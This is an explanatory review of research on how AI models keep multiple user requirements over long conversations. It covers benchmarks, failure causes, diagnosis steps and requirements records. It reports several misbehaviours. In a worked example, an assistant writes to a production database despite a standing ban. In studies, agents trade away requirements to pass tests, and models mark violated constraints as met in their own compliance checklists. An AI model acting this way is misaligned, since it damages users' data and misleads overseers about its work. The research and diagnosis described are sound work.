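Ye and colleagues tested this by giving 17 models three kinds of history: their own earlier answers, GPT-5.5's answers, or the user's messages alone. In tasks where the user repeatedly revised prices, dates or quotas, the models scored 61% with their own answers and 75% with either of the other two histories, so their own outdated summaries seem to have lowered their scores. In tasks that depended on a fact the user had mentioned in passing, GPT-5.5's answers raised the score from 44% to 53%, apparently because they restated the fact as a firm condition. The source of the history made almost no difference in the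 tasks about withholding action.

The experiment had only one run and one judge. The paper's summary row also mistakenly lists an average gain of 13.9 points from GPT-5.5's answers, but the three results average 7.5. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that fixed transcripts can hide a problem that users will encounter.

Task selection could also hide an effect of length. Xu and colleagues discarded every task that the strong model couldn't solve in eight attempts. If longer conversations were harder, this filter would have removed more of them and left the easier ones. The filter should have weakened the effect of the number of requirements too, but that effect was still large.

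The choice of models is a less convincing explanation. SEQUOR tested mostly small open-weight models, but nine of ComplexIF's 14 models are also open-weight. Both papers tested GPT-OSS 120B, which lost 36 points over 50 turns in SEQUOR.

The two results are therefore compatible. The number of requirements is the main concern in sessions of up to ten turns, but length also matters in sessions of 30 or 50 turns. No experiment has yet varied length alone.

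### Do success rates multiply?

A common way to estimate how often a model will meet several requirements at once is to multiply its success rates on each. If a model meets each requirement with probability q, and its failures are independent, it meets all k of them with probability q^k. A model that meets a single requirement 41% of the time would then meet three together about 7% of the time (0.41^3 ≈ 0.07).

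ComplexIF's results are consistently better than this. The table compares the rule with the observed pass rates on the formatting tasks, in percent.

| Model | One requirement | Three, by multiplication | Three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 21 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.4 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues report that with three requirements, most models keep about a third of their single-requirement rate. Under the multiplication rule, that share should depend heavily on how good the model is. Claude Opus 4.6 should keep 17% and Qwen3 32B 3%, but they keep 38% and 26%.

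The rule fails because failures cluster in the same tasks. Suppose a model meets each requirement 70% of the time on easy tasks and 12% of the time on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. It then meets 41% of requirements on average. If each task has three requirements, the model meets all three on 34% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, which is 17% of tasks overall. Xu and colleagues offer the same explanation, that some tasks are hard for every requirement in them.

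The rule can also be too optimistic when requirements are in tension with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as their number rises. In the import service example, the request for faster imports makes the memory limit harder to meet, and the ban on third-party packages rules out some ways to satisfy both. An assistant that could easily meet each requirement alone may still fail to meet them all together.

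For requirements that don't conflict, multiplication gives a cautious estimate of the chance that an answer meets all of them:

| Success rate for each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A few difficult requirements usually account for most of the risk. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, an older model, followed single style rules for code. The model always included a licence notice, used the right indentation and documented its functions. It followed a rule about comparisons 99% of the time, a line-length limit 87% of the time and a rule on the length of variable names 79% of the time. Multiplying all six rates gives 68%, and multiplying only the last two gives 69%. Dropping the four easy rules would therefore barely help, while an automatic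 formatter that fixed line lengths would help considerably.

### The limit of "150 to 200 instructions"

Advice for users of coding assistants often includes a specific limit on the number of instructions. *Context Engineering Best Practices for LLM-Powered Code Agents* (2025) summarizes a guide from the company HumanLayer, which says leading models can reliably follow about 150 to 200 instructions. According to the summary, the guide adds that Claude Code's built-in instructions already account for about 50 of these, so users should keep their instruction files short.

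The number comes from a test of how many specified keywords a model can include in a report, not how many requirements it can keep through a long conversation. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from the software company Arize, traces the number to a benchmark called IFScale after its writer heard it in a talk by Dexter Horthy. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFScale, asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of keywords. With 500 keywords, the longest list, the best model included 68% of them.

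The figure of 150 seems to come from two models' results. According to *priority saturation*, a page of online notes, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined sharply. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o declined quickly even with short lists.

IFScale measured how many words a model from early 2025 could work into one document, with the whole list in a single message. The requirements were all of one easy kind, and none changed. A model can also score nearly perfectly on individual keywords and still leave at least one out of most documents. If it includes each keyword 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it has only a 22% chance of including all 150. The results provide little evidence about whether an assistant can respect even 20 varied requirements that a user has stated over 30 turns.

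The benchmark also no longer supports a limit of 150 to 200 instructions. Arize repeated the test with 2026 models and found that they could handle roughly ten times as many. Short instruction files may still be a good idea for other reasons.

### Which models the figures describe

None of the four multi-turn papers includes results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Hy-MultiTurn comes closest, having tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July 2026. The strongest models in ComplexIF were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the strongest in EvolIF were GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. SEQUOR tested only one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, along with ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, GPT-oss and GLM families.

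Newer models probably score higher on all four. Arize's result suggests this, although it concerns single messages. The restarted coding tasks described earlier included GPT-6 Astra, but they did not vary the number of requirements or turns.

The specific pass rates will probably go out of date sooner than the finding that adding requirements lowers them. In ComplexIF, stronger models started from a higher pass rate, but most lost about the same proportion of it as weaker ones when the number of requirements rose from one to three. Only the two Gemini models did clearly better, keeping about half of their initial rate. It is harder to predict whether newer models will also decline over 50 turns, because the evidence comes almost entirely from small models. Canaverde and colleagues have released SEQUOR's data and code, so anyone with access to a newer model can test this.

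### A trial with thirty conversations

An engineer can also test their own assistant on their own kind of work. They should choose about five typical requirements and decide in advance what counts as meeting each one. They then write a script of user messages as long as their usual sessions, with the requirements at realistic points and a final request that doesn't repeat them. For the import service, the five requirements could appear between turns 1 and 14, and the request for faster imports at turn 30.

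The engineer runs the script in 30 separate conversations, with the same model, settings and harness they use at work. The assistant should write all its own answers, since a prepared transcript could hide the effect of its earlier mistakes. The task should vary between conversations, for instance in file format, so that the result doesn't depend on a single example. Thirty answers from one long conversation are no substitute, because a mistake at one turn makes the same mistake more likely at the next.

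A conversation passes if the final answer meets all five requirements. Suppose 24 of the 30 pass, which is 80%. The true rate could still be quite different, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, shows by how much:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 0.8, n is the number of conversations, 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is about 63% to 90%. This is precise enough to show that the assistant needs checking, but not to choose between two similar assistants. If a second assistant passed 18 of 30, the difference could still be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 250 conversations.

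The engineer should also record which requirements failed. If five of the six failures involve the memory limit, an automatic memory test will help more than a shorter list of requirements.

If all 30 conversations pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% by the same formula. That may be acceptable for the log format, but it is far too high for R3, where one failure could damage live data. For a requirement like R3, the engineer should give the assistant credentials that can't write to the production database.

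## Finding out why a requirement was broken

A trial like this shows how often an assistant breaks a requirement but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the harness has dropped the requirement from the model's input, someone has to put it back. If the requirement is still there and the model can repeat it word for word, a reminder may not help much. In one experiment, seven models restated their requirements almost perfectly, yet the worst model broke or stretched at least one requirement in more than 90% of conversations.

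### Four questions, in order

The engineer should first confirm that the answer really breaks the requirement and that the requirement is in force. Four questions then narrow down the cause:

1. Was the requirement still in the model's input? The harness's log of what it sent to the model can settle this. The transcript on the screen can't, because compaction may have replaced the relevant turn with a summary.
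2. Can the model restate the requirement? The engineer copies the conversation up to the faulty answer and asks in the copy, so that the question doesn't affect the original.
3. Did the model misread it? A model may repeat "never write to the production database" correctly and still not recognise which connection setting leads to that database.
4. Did the model give it up for another goal? A later request, such as one for more speed, may have pulled the other way.

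This order saves work, because a model can't misread or trade away a requirement it never received. The evidence also gets weaker down the list. Checking a log settles the first question, while the fourth requires inferring why the model wrote what it did. If none of the four explains the failure, the model may have tried to comply and failed, as most models did with the story whose 26 sentences had to start with the letters A to Z in order.

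### How failures divide among the causes

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of coding agents into similar categories. A language model wrote requirements for each of 358 programming tasks from 23 repositories, such as which files the agent could edit, which tests it had to run first and what it had to report. Each agent received the task and all its requirements in a single message. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 19% of tasks.

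For seven other models, each in two harnesses, a language model then assigned every one of 20,726 failed checks to a cause:

| Cause | What the label means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | The agent shows no sign of trying to meet the requirement | 38.2% |
| Deprioritised | The agent understood it but favoured another goal, such as passing the tests | 21.9% |
| Partial compliance | The agent met it in part, for example in some files but not all | 14.5% |
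| Misunderstood | The agent tried to comply but had the wrong idea of what it meant | 13.3% |
| Harness interference | The harness cut the input, gave conflicting instructions or lacked a tool | 6.9% |
| Lack of ability | The agent tried to comply but made a technical mistake | 5.2% |

The figure for misunderstood requirements is the remainder after the other five.

These shares are a rough guide at best. The labelling model worked from the requirement's wording and the judge's reasons for failing the answer, and it had to pick the most likely cause even when the evidence was unclear. Nobody asked the agents to restate the requirements, so an agent that notices a requirement and silently ignores it leaves the same evidence as one that never noticed it. The first row is therefore probably too high and the second too low.

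The harness's 6.9% share also understates how much it matters. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of all checks in the OpenCode harness but only 30.8% in Cline. Zhu and colleagues point out that a harness's prompts and tools can affect whether a model detects a requirement, and the labelling model would record such a failure as "not perceived". An engineer who sees many unexplained failures should therefore try the same model in another harness before attributing them to the model.

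The most likely cause also depends on the kind of requirement. Failures to follow a prescribed workflow or run the right tests were mostly labelled "not perceived". When agents changed more than they were allowed to, the most common label was "deprioritised". A few requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Five engineers reviewed the requirements for 50 of the tasks and judged 94% of them feasible.

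### Models that restate a requirement and break it anyway

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested the second question directly. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields, each with a research question, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief asks for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts the size of measles outbreaks in US counties. Its hard constraints exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and its banned moves include adding a simulation of how the disease spreads.

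Seven models wrote proposals for every brief under four conditions, twice each. After 12 failed attempts, this left 2,116 runs. The conditions were:

- a single request and a single proposal;
- six turns in which the user mostly just wrote "Continue.";
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel and more publishable" and "Add one more component";
- the same six turns of pressure, plus checkpoints after turns 2 and 4 at which the model had to go back over the brief.

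In every condition, the models had standing instructions to track the hard constraints and refuse any refinement that would break one. The user's latest message therefore couldn't justify adding a component that broke the budget limit.

After each of the first five turns in the longer conversations, the test software copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves word for word. This request is called the restatement probe. The reply never entered the main conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder.

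Passing the probe shows that the model can find and reproduce the requirements when asked, but not how much they influenced the model while it was writing its proposal. The probe does not test memory, because the copy still contained the brief and the model could look up the answer. Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

The models reproduced 97% of the items on the last probe. Nearly all the missing ones came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose replies had hit a length limit, and it scored 100% when Kruthof raised the limit. The knows-but-violates rate is the share of runs under pressure in which the model passed the last probe, with at least 80% of the items correct, but a judge found that its final proposal did not fully respect every hard constraint. Two LLM judges scored the same proposals:

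| Model | Rate according to Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges differ so much because most proposals were close to the cut-off. They scored adherence from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a failure. About 85% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, and GPT-5.4 scored proposals about half a point lower on average, which was enough to make many of them fail. Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 best and agreed closely on how much pressure lowered the scores, but the individual percentages are much less certain.

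### How serious the failures were

"Knows but violates" is a harsh name for most of these cases. Under the Claude judge, 91% of the runs counted as failures scored 3, which means that the proposal violated no hard constraint but stretched one or handled it ambiguously.

The result also depends on how the judge assesses the proposals. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked each constraint separately, it found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed 6.2% of them on average. No brief has more than eight constraints, so at that rate at most half of Sonnet's proposals could have contained a failure. Based on the same judge's overall scores, 75% of them did.

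Human raters were stricter than the judge. Three volunteers and Kruthof labelled proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Of the 486 constraints that both the humans and the judge assessed, the humans flagged 61, including 27 as outright violations, while the judge flagged 26 and labelled none as outright violations. Across all the constraints the humans flagged, not only those in this shared set, they labelled slightly more than half as violated rather than stretched. The finding that most failures were only stretches therefore depends on the judge's labels, and the human labels don't support it.

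Part of this gap may exist because the judge, unlike the human raters, read the checklist at the end of most proposals, in which the model marked its own work as compliant. The human labels are not a firm standard either, since individual raters found anywhere from 15 to 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals.

Much of the problem also existed before the user applied any pressure. In the original scoring, where GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Claude judged the rest, 33% of single-request proposals did not fully respect at least one constraint, compared with 31% after six turns of mostly "Continue." and 53% after six turns of pressure. The content of the user's requests therefore made a difference, while a few extra turns by themselves did not, which fits the earlier finding that length has no detectable effect within ten turns. Human labelers also found outright violations more often under pressure,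 in 15 of 41 proposals compared with 2 of 26 single-request proposals.

### What restating a requirement can't reveal

A passed probe reveals little about why a requirement was broken, as the measles brief shows. In its first proposal, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. The user had not yet asked for anything novel, so a request for novelty can't explain the error. It looks more like a copying mistake, which the model then repeated in every later checklist. When probed after turns 2 and 4, the model gave the limit as 1,000. When probed after turn 5, it correctly gave 10,000, but in its final proposal it wrote 1,000 again and marked the constraint as met. An engineer who asks only once may therefore get a misleading answer.

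Asking a model whether it has complied is even less useful. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge had marked a constraint as stretched or violated in proposals by the five commercial models. The models' closing checklists included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and as unmet in none.

Checkpoints helped only some models. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, from 99% to 87% for Sonnet. It hardly changed for Llama (93% to 92%) or Flash-Lite (76% to 72%), and stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters found an outright violation in 10 of 28 proposals with checkpoints, about the same share as without them. This suggests that losing track of the brief was not the only cause of violations, since reviewing it should then have helped every model.

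The timing may have been part of the problem. Flash-Lite failed to meet the requirements in 42% of its first proposals, 79% after the first request for novelty and 87% by turn 5. The first checkpoint came after turn 2, when most of this increase had already happened. A more specific reminder worked somewhat better for Flash-Lite, whose failure rate fell from 76% to 50% when a second model named the broken constraint before the next turn. The three other models tested showed no clear improvement.

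Kruthof does not claim to know why the models break requirements they can recite. One plausible explanation is that they give too much weight to the latest request. A request to add a component makes a budget harder to keep, and under pressure the models failed resource limits more often than any other type of constraint, at 26%. However, only seven of the 234 constraints were resource limits.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to programming. In a small pilot with ten coding briefs, Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, but it also fell short in 19 of 20 single requests. The judge found no outright violations in the coding runs.

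### When the record is right and the answer is wrong

Giving the model a written list of the requirements doesn't solve this problem either. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 816 puzzles about scheduling, seating plans and logic. The user added one to three constraints per turn for four to ten turns. The benchmark is also called DRIFT-Bench, but it is unrelated to the research briefs.

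After each turn, software added the new constraints to a requirements record. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then checked first whether the constraints in the record were consistent with each other, and then whether the model's answer satisfied them. If one constraint is that Bob is not on Tuesday and the schedule puts him there, the answer violates that constraint even though the record is consistent. Kawada calls this satisfiable drift.

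When an answer failed, the software reported the type of error to the model and let it try again up to twice. This raised accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points over the best method without repair. Of the remaining errors, 98% to 100% were satisfiable drift, which was also hard to fix. On the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, retrying corrected 66% of incomplete first answers but only 4% of those that conflicted with the record.

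The figure of 98% to 100% is less surprising than it seems because the puzzle generator accepted a new constraint only if it was consistent with all the earlier ones. Contradictions could therefore arise only when the software recorded a constraint wrongly. Users in real projects make conflicting demands, so contradictions would probably be more common there.

Kawada describes the remaining errors as forgetting, but the models had the record in their input. Many of the errors may instead have occurred because the models couldn't solve the puzzles. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 87% of the time on scheduling but only 36% on seating plans, although the seating puzzles had slightly fewer constraints. Seating eight people around a table under a dozen conditions is hard. A model can have a correct record of the requirements and still answer incorrectly, so a wrong answer doesn't show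 that it forgot one.

### Prohibitions and positive requirements

Some evidence suggests that models stop following prohibitions sooner than instructions to include something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with twelve models. In each trial, the model helped investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, it read a document with eight rules. Three required it to include a phrase in every answer, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

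Results for each rule are available for only four of the models. The table shows the percentage of summaries that complied at turns 5, 16 and 25 in ordinary conversations. Each percentage is based on about 30 trials.

| Model | No bullet points | Begin with "STATUS:" | Include the incident number | End with "[AUDIT-OK]" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73, 33, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 93, 100 |
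| Qwen 3.5 | 60, 27, 10 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 47, 40, 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77, 60, 63 | 57, 100, 100 | 37, 97, 100 | 43, 80, 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest contrast between following a ban and including required phrases. Its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while two of the three required phrases appeared every time. Gemma showed no decline. Nemotron's compliance with the ban went up and down, and it included the required phrases less reliably early on than later.

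The pattern also depends heavily on one rule. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at or above 87% in all four models. Bullet points are an obvious choice for a detailed summary, so this ban went against both the model's habits and the user's request. The rule also required numbered lists instead, and the program would have counted a dash under a numbered item as a breach.

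Gamage proposes that the rules receive less of the model's attention as more text accumulates after them, but this is inferred, because the experiment could not observe attention inside the models. A required phrase may also reinforce itself. Each answer that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy, while an answer without bullet points contains no visible example of following the ban, and an answer with them gives the model an example of breaking it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. Neither explains why Qwen so often left out "[AUDIT-OK]", which would have reinforced itself in the same way as "STATUS:".

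Two of the other studies suggest the opposite. In DriftBench, models failed prohibitions less often than any other type of hard constraint (2.5% over all conditions). Zhu and colleagues found that agents did better on security, dependencies and limits on what they could edit (average compliance of 67% to 72%) than on reporting (41%). They note that the first group often consists of prohibitions and boundaries, which a cautious agent can respect by doing nothing.

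A ban is easy to keep unless the assistant's habits or the current task lead it toward the forbidden action. This probably matters more than whether the requirement is phrased as "never" or "always". For example, R3 is easy to respect while the assistant edits a log format, but harder when it needs a large database to test against.

### Diagnosing a breach of R3

Suppose that at turn 30 the assistant tests its faster import code by loading a large file into the production database. The engineer should first revoke the assistant's write access and save the harness's log and a copy of the conversation. R3 dates from turn 4 and the engineer never changed it, so the thousands of new rows in the database clearly violate it.

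The engineer then looks in the log for the input the model received just before it issued the write command. This may differ from the input at the start of turn 30, because the assistant could have read many files in between. If R3 is missing from that input, or a summary has weakened it to "prefer the test database", the engineer can stop searching and needs to change how the harness shortens the conversation.

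If R3 is there in full, the engineer copies the conversation up to the write command, replaces the database connection with a dummy, and asks the model to list every requirement in force. It's better to do this with ten copies than one because answers can vary between runs, as they did when Flash-Lite alternated between 1,000 and 10,000. If R3 is missing from several of the lists, the model doesn't reliably retrieve it from turn 4, and the engineer can try repeating it next to the request.

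If all ten lists include R3, the engineer next asks, in fresh copies, which database the connection setting leads to. If the model answers that it is a test copy, it could recall R3 but did not recognize that the rule covered this database. The engineer can fix this by naming the production server in R3. The engineer should also read what the assistant wrote just before the command, because a direct question may prompt it to look more carefully than it did at the time.

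If the model identifies the database correctly, it may have broken R3 to get a realistic speed test. Its own explanation is weak evidence, since it will give a plausible reason whether or not it was the real one. The engineer can get better evidence by rerunning turn 30 from the copy 20 times with the dummy connection, and another 20 times after adding a large test database and mentioning it in the request. If the assistant tries to write to production in 8 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, the lack of a suitable test database was very probably the cause, and providing one lets the assistant meet both demands.

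The assistant may also behave correctly in all 20 unchanged reruns. In that case the breach was a rare event, and the engineer may never find its cause. Twenty clean runs don't rule out another breach, so the assistant's write access should stay revoked.

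## Recording requirements as they are stated

The engineer could diagnose the breach of R3 because they already knew that R3 dated from turn 4 and that nobody had changed it since. A requirements record keeps such facts in one place. It also lets the engineer give the assistant all the requirements at once, which helps because models do much worse when they receive a task in pieces. In the best-known experiment, their scores fell by 39% on average. A language model can draft the record from the conversation, but the user has to check the entries because the model may miss a requirement or add one that nobody stated.

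### What each entry contains

An entry needs eight fields, and each has a counterpart in systems engineering:

| Field | Content | Practice it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that never changes, such as R5 | Unique identifiers, which NASA advises for every requirement |
| Exact words | What the user wrote, copied without changes | Tracing back to the original statements, which Gotel and Finkelstein found was often inadequate |
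| Turn | Where the user wrote it | Recording the source, the upward path in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard |
| Statement | One sentence that someone can test | The same standard's criteria for a good requirement |
| Priority | How serious a breach would be | Priority ratings, an attribute the standard suggests storing |
| Status | Unconfirmed, in force, replaced or withdrawn | Change control |
| Check | How someone will decide whether an answer complies | The verification matrix, which pairs each requirement with a method |
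| Links | The code and tests that depend on it | The traceability matrix |

The assistant and the checker work from the statement of the requirement, and the user's exact words let anyone check whether that statement is right. If the user's words had appeared next to the number, a reader could have immediately spotted the wrong population limit that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave in the measles brief.

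### Turning a message into a testable statement

Three of the standard's criteria matter most in a conversation. A requirement should be singular (it states one thing), unambiguous (it has only one reading) and verifiable (someone can show whether the result meets it).

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, provides a practical test for the first criterion. Its unit is the smallest behaviour that someone can add, withdraw and test separately. If the user could withdraw half of an entry and keep the other half, the entry should be split in two.

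The table applies the criteria to two vague messages, one about software and one about hardware.

| Message | Problem | Question for the user | Entries after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make search quick and deal with typos sensibly" | It contains two requirements, and "quick" and "sensibly" could mean many things | How long may a search take, and on how much data? What should a misspelled word return? | A search of 100,000 records returns results within one second. A term with one wrong letter returns the same results as the correct spelling. |
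| "The bracket should be as light as possible" | No measured weight would show that the bracket complies | What is the most it may weigh? What load must it carry? | The bracket weighs at most 120 g. The bracket carries 40 kg without bending permanently. |

The numbers have to come from the user. An assistant can suggest a limit of one second, but it should mark the entry as unconfirmed until the user agrees.

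### The record for the import service

At turn 30, the record for the import service could look like this:

| | Exact words (turn) | Statement | Priority | Status | Check | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | "Standard library only" (1) | The service uses no module from outside the standard library | normal | in force | compare its imports with the list of standard modules | whole service |
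| R2 | "No row gets in without a timestamp" (1) | The service rejects every row that has no timestamp | high | in force | import a file in which one row has no timestamp | row parser |
| R3 | "Never write to the production database" (4) | Neither the assistant nor the service writes to the production database | critical | in force | attempt a write with the credentials each of them uses, which the database must refuse | connection settings |
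| R4 | "It should log in JSON" (9) | Every line of the log is valid JSON | normal | in force | parse every line | logging code |
| R5 | "Max 512 MB of memory" (14), "make that 256" (22) | The service uses at most 256 MB of memory | high | in force at 256 MB | measure peak memory on a large file | file reader |
| R6 | "Add an `audit_log` function" (18), "drop `audit_log`" (26) | The service has an `audit_log` function | normal | withdrawn | search the code for the name | `audit_log` |

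Writing the statements exposes gaps in the original messages. The ban in R3 could apply to the finished service, to the assistant while it works, or to both. The statement applies it to both, so the engineer has to confirm it. R2 leaves open whether one bad row should stop the whole import, and its statement should leave that open until the engineer decides. R6 stays in the record so that anyone who finds `audit_log` in later code can recognise it as a relapse.

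### Which practices suit a conversation

Identifiers, sources and exact wording carry over easily, because copying a sentence and its turn number from the transcript takes a few seconds.

Other practices need to change. On a large project, reviewers formally approve the requirements before work begins, but in a chat the user can read a short list and reply "yes". Users won't write "shall", so the wording in the record has to make each requirement precise. NASA's advice to make one person responsible for upkeep still applies. The user remains responsible for the content, but a model can draft it.

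A short chat doesn't justify a written rationale and risk rating for every requirement, formal reviews, or links to every piece of design and code. For three requirements over six turns, a bulleted list in the final request is enough. The full record is more useful when the work lasts several days, when requirements change, or when one of them is as serious as R3. This advice reflects how much work each practice takes, because the evidence for their benefits comes from large engineering projects.

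### Stating everything at once or adding as one goes

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model receives a task in pieces. They took 90 to 120 complete instructions for each of six kinds of task from existing benchmarks. They split each instruction into "shards" with the help of a language model and reviewed every one. The first shard gives the goal, such as "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Each later shard adds one detail, for example that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

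GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The model under test was not told that more information would follow. Software scored each attempted answer and kept the best score, so the model had several chances to succeed. In two comparison settings, the models received either the original instruction or a single message with all the shards in a bulleted list. Running each instruction ten times per setting on 15 models produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

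The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, are typical:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

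The average fall of 39% is relative, so models kept about 61% of their original score. The paper's introduction also mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative fall of only 28%, but the full results support the larger figure. With all the shards in one message, models kept 95% of their score, so the splitting and rewording explain little of the loss.

### Lower ability or lower reliability

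Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by 50 points on average.

This division depends partly on the definitions. Answers to four of the six tasks are either right or wrong. For these tasks, the usual percentile formula gives an instruction the full aptitude score whether a model solves it in two of ten runs or in eight, so a fall from eight successes to two would not count as lower aptitude. The finding does show that models could often still solve the task, so a second attempt may succeed.

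Models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on it. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Translation was an exception, because a model can translate new sentences without revising the earlier ones. The risk is probably greatest when a new requirement affects the whole solution, as a memory limit does.

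### Recaps and restarts

Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes scores for two remedies on the four tasks graded as right or wrong. A recap repeats every shard in one extra message at the end. The "snowball" method repeats all earlier shards at every turn.

| Model | Original instruction | One shard per turn | With a recap | With snowball |
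|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. But it also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, which a real user may not know, and gave it another attempt. The researchers say the snowball method recovers 15% to 20% of the loss, but these scores imply 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Warning the model at the start that details might arrive gradually improved scores by only about 1%.

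Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, and suggest asking the model to compile them. The evidence for this is indirect, because their single-message tests used complete lists that the researchers had prepared and reviewed, rather than lists compiled by a model. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average score only from 53.6% to 54.7% and lowered its score on database queries. It is therefore safer to restart from a record that the user has checked.

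For coding, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends combining settled requirements and open questions in one specification, and restarting when corrections no longer change the agent's approach. It also warns against treating 39% as an estimate for coding agents, because the models in the experiment didn't use tools, receive error messages or edit files.

The simulated user is another limitation. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, since real users may never supply all the details. But many developers correct the assistant's wrong assumptions, which the simulated user never did. The loss in real conversations could therefore be larger or smaller.

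### Results for newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Other reruns vary more. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fell from 91% to 48.5% on the four right-or-wrong tasks, a relative loss of 47%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used all six tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so the test's set-up affects the size of the loss. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, and in this one the newest model lost about 30% less than GPT-4o.

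Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had them write the final answer again. On tasks graded as right or wrong, this corrected the answer in 51% of the failed conversations but made it wrong in 15% of the successful ones. It made code worse for four of the five models. An engineer who restarts a coding conversation should therefore probably keep the working code and discard only the discussion.

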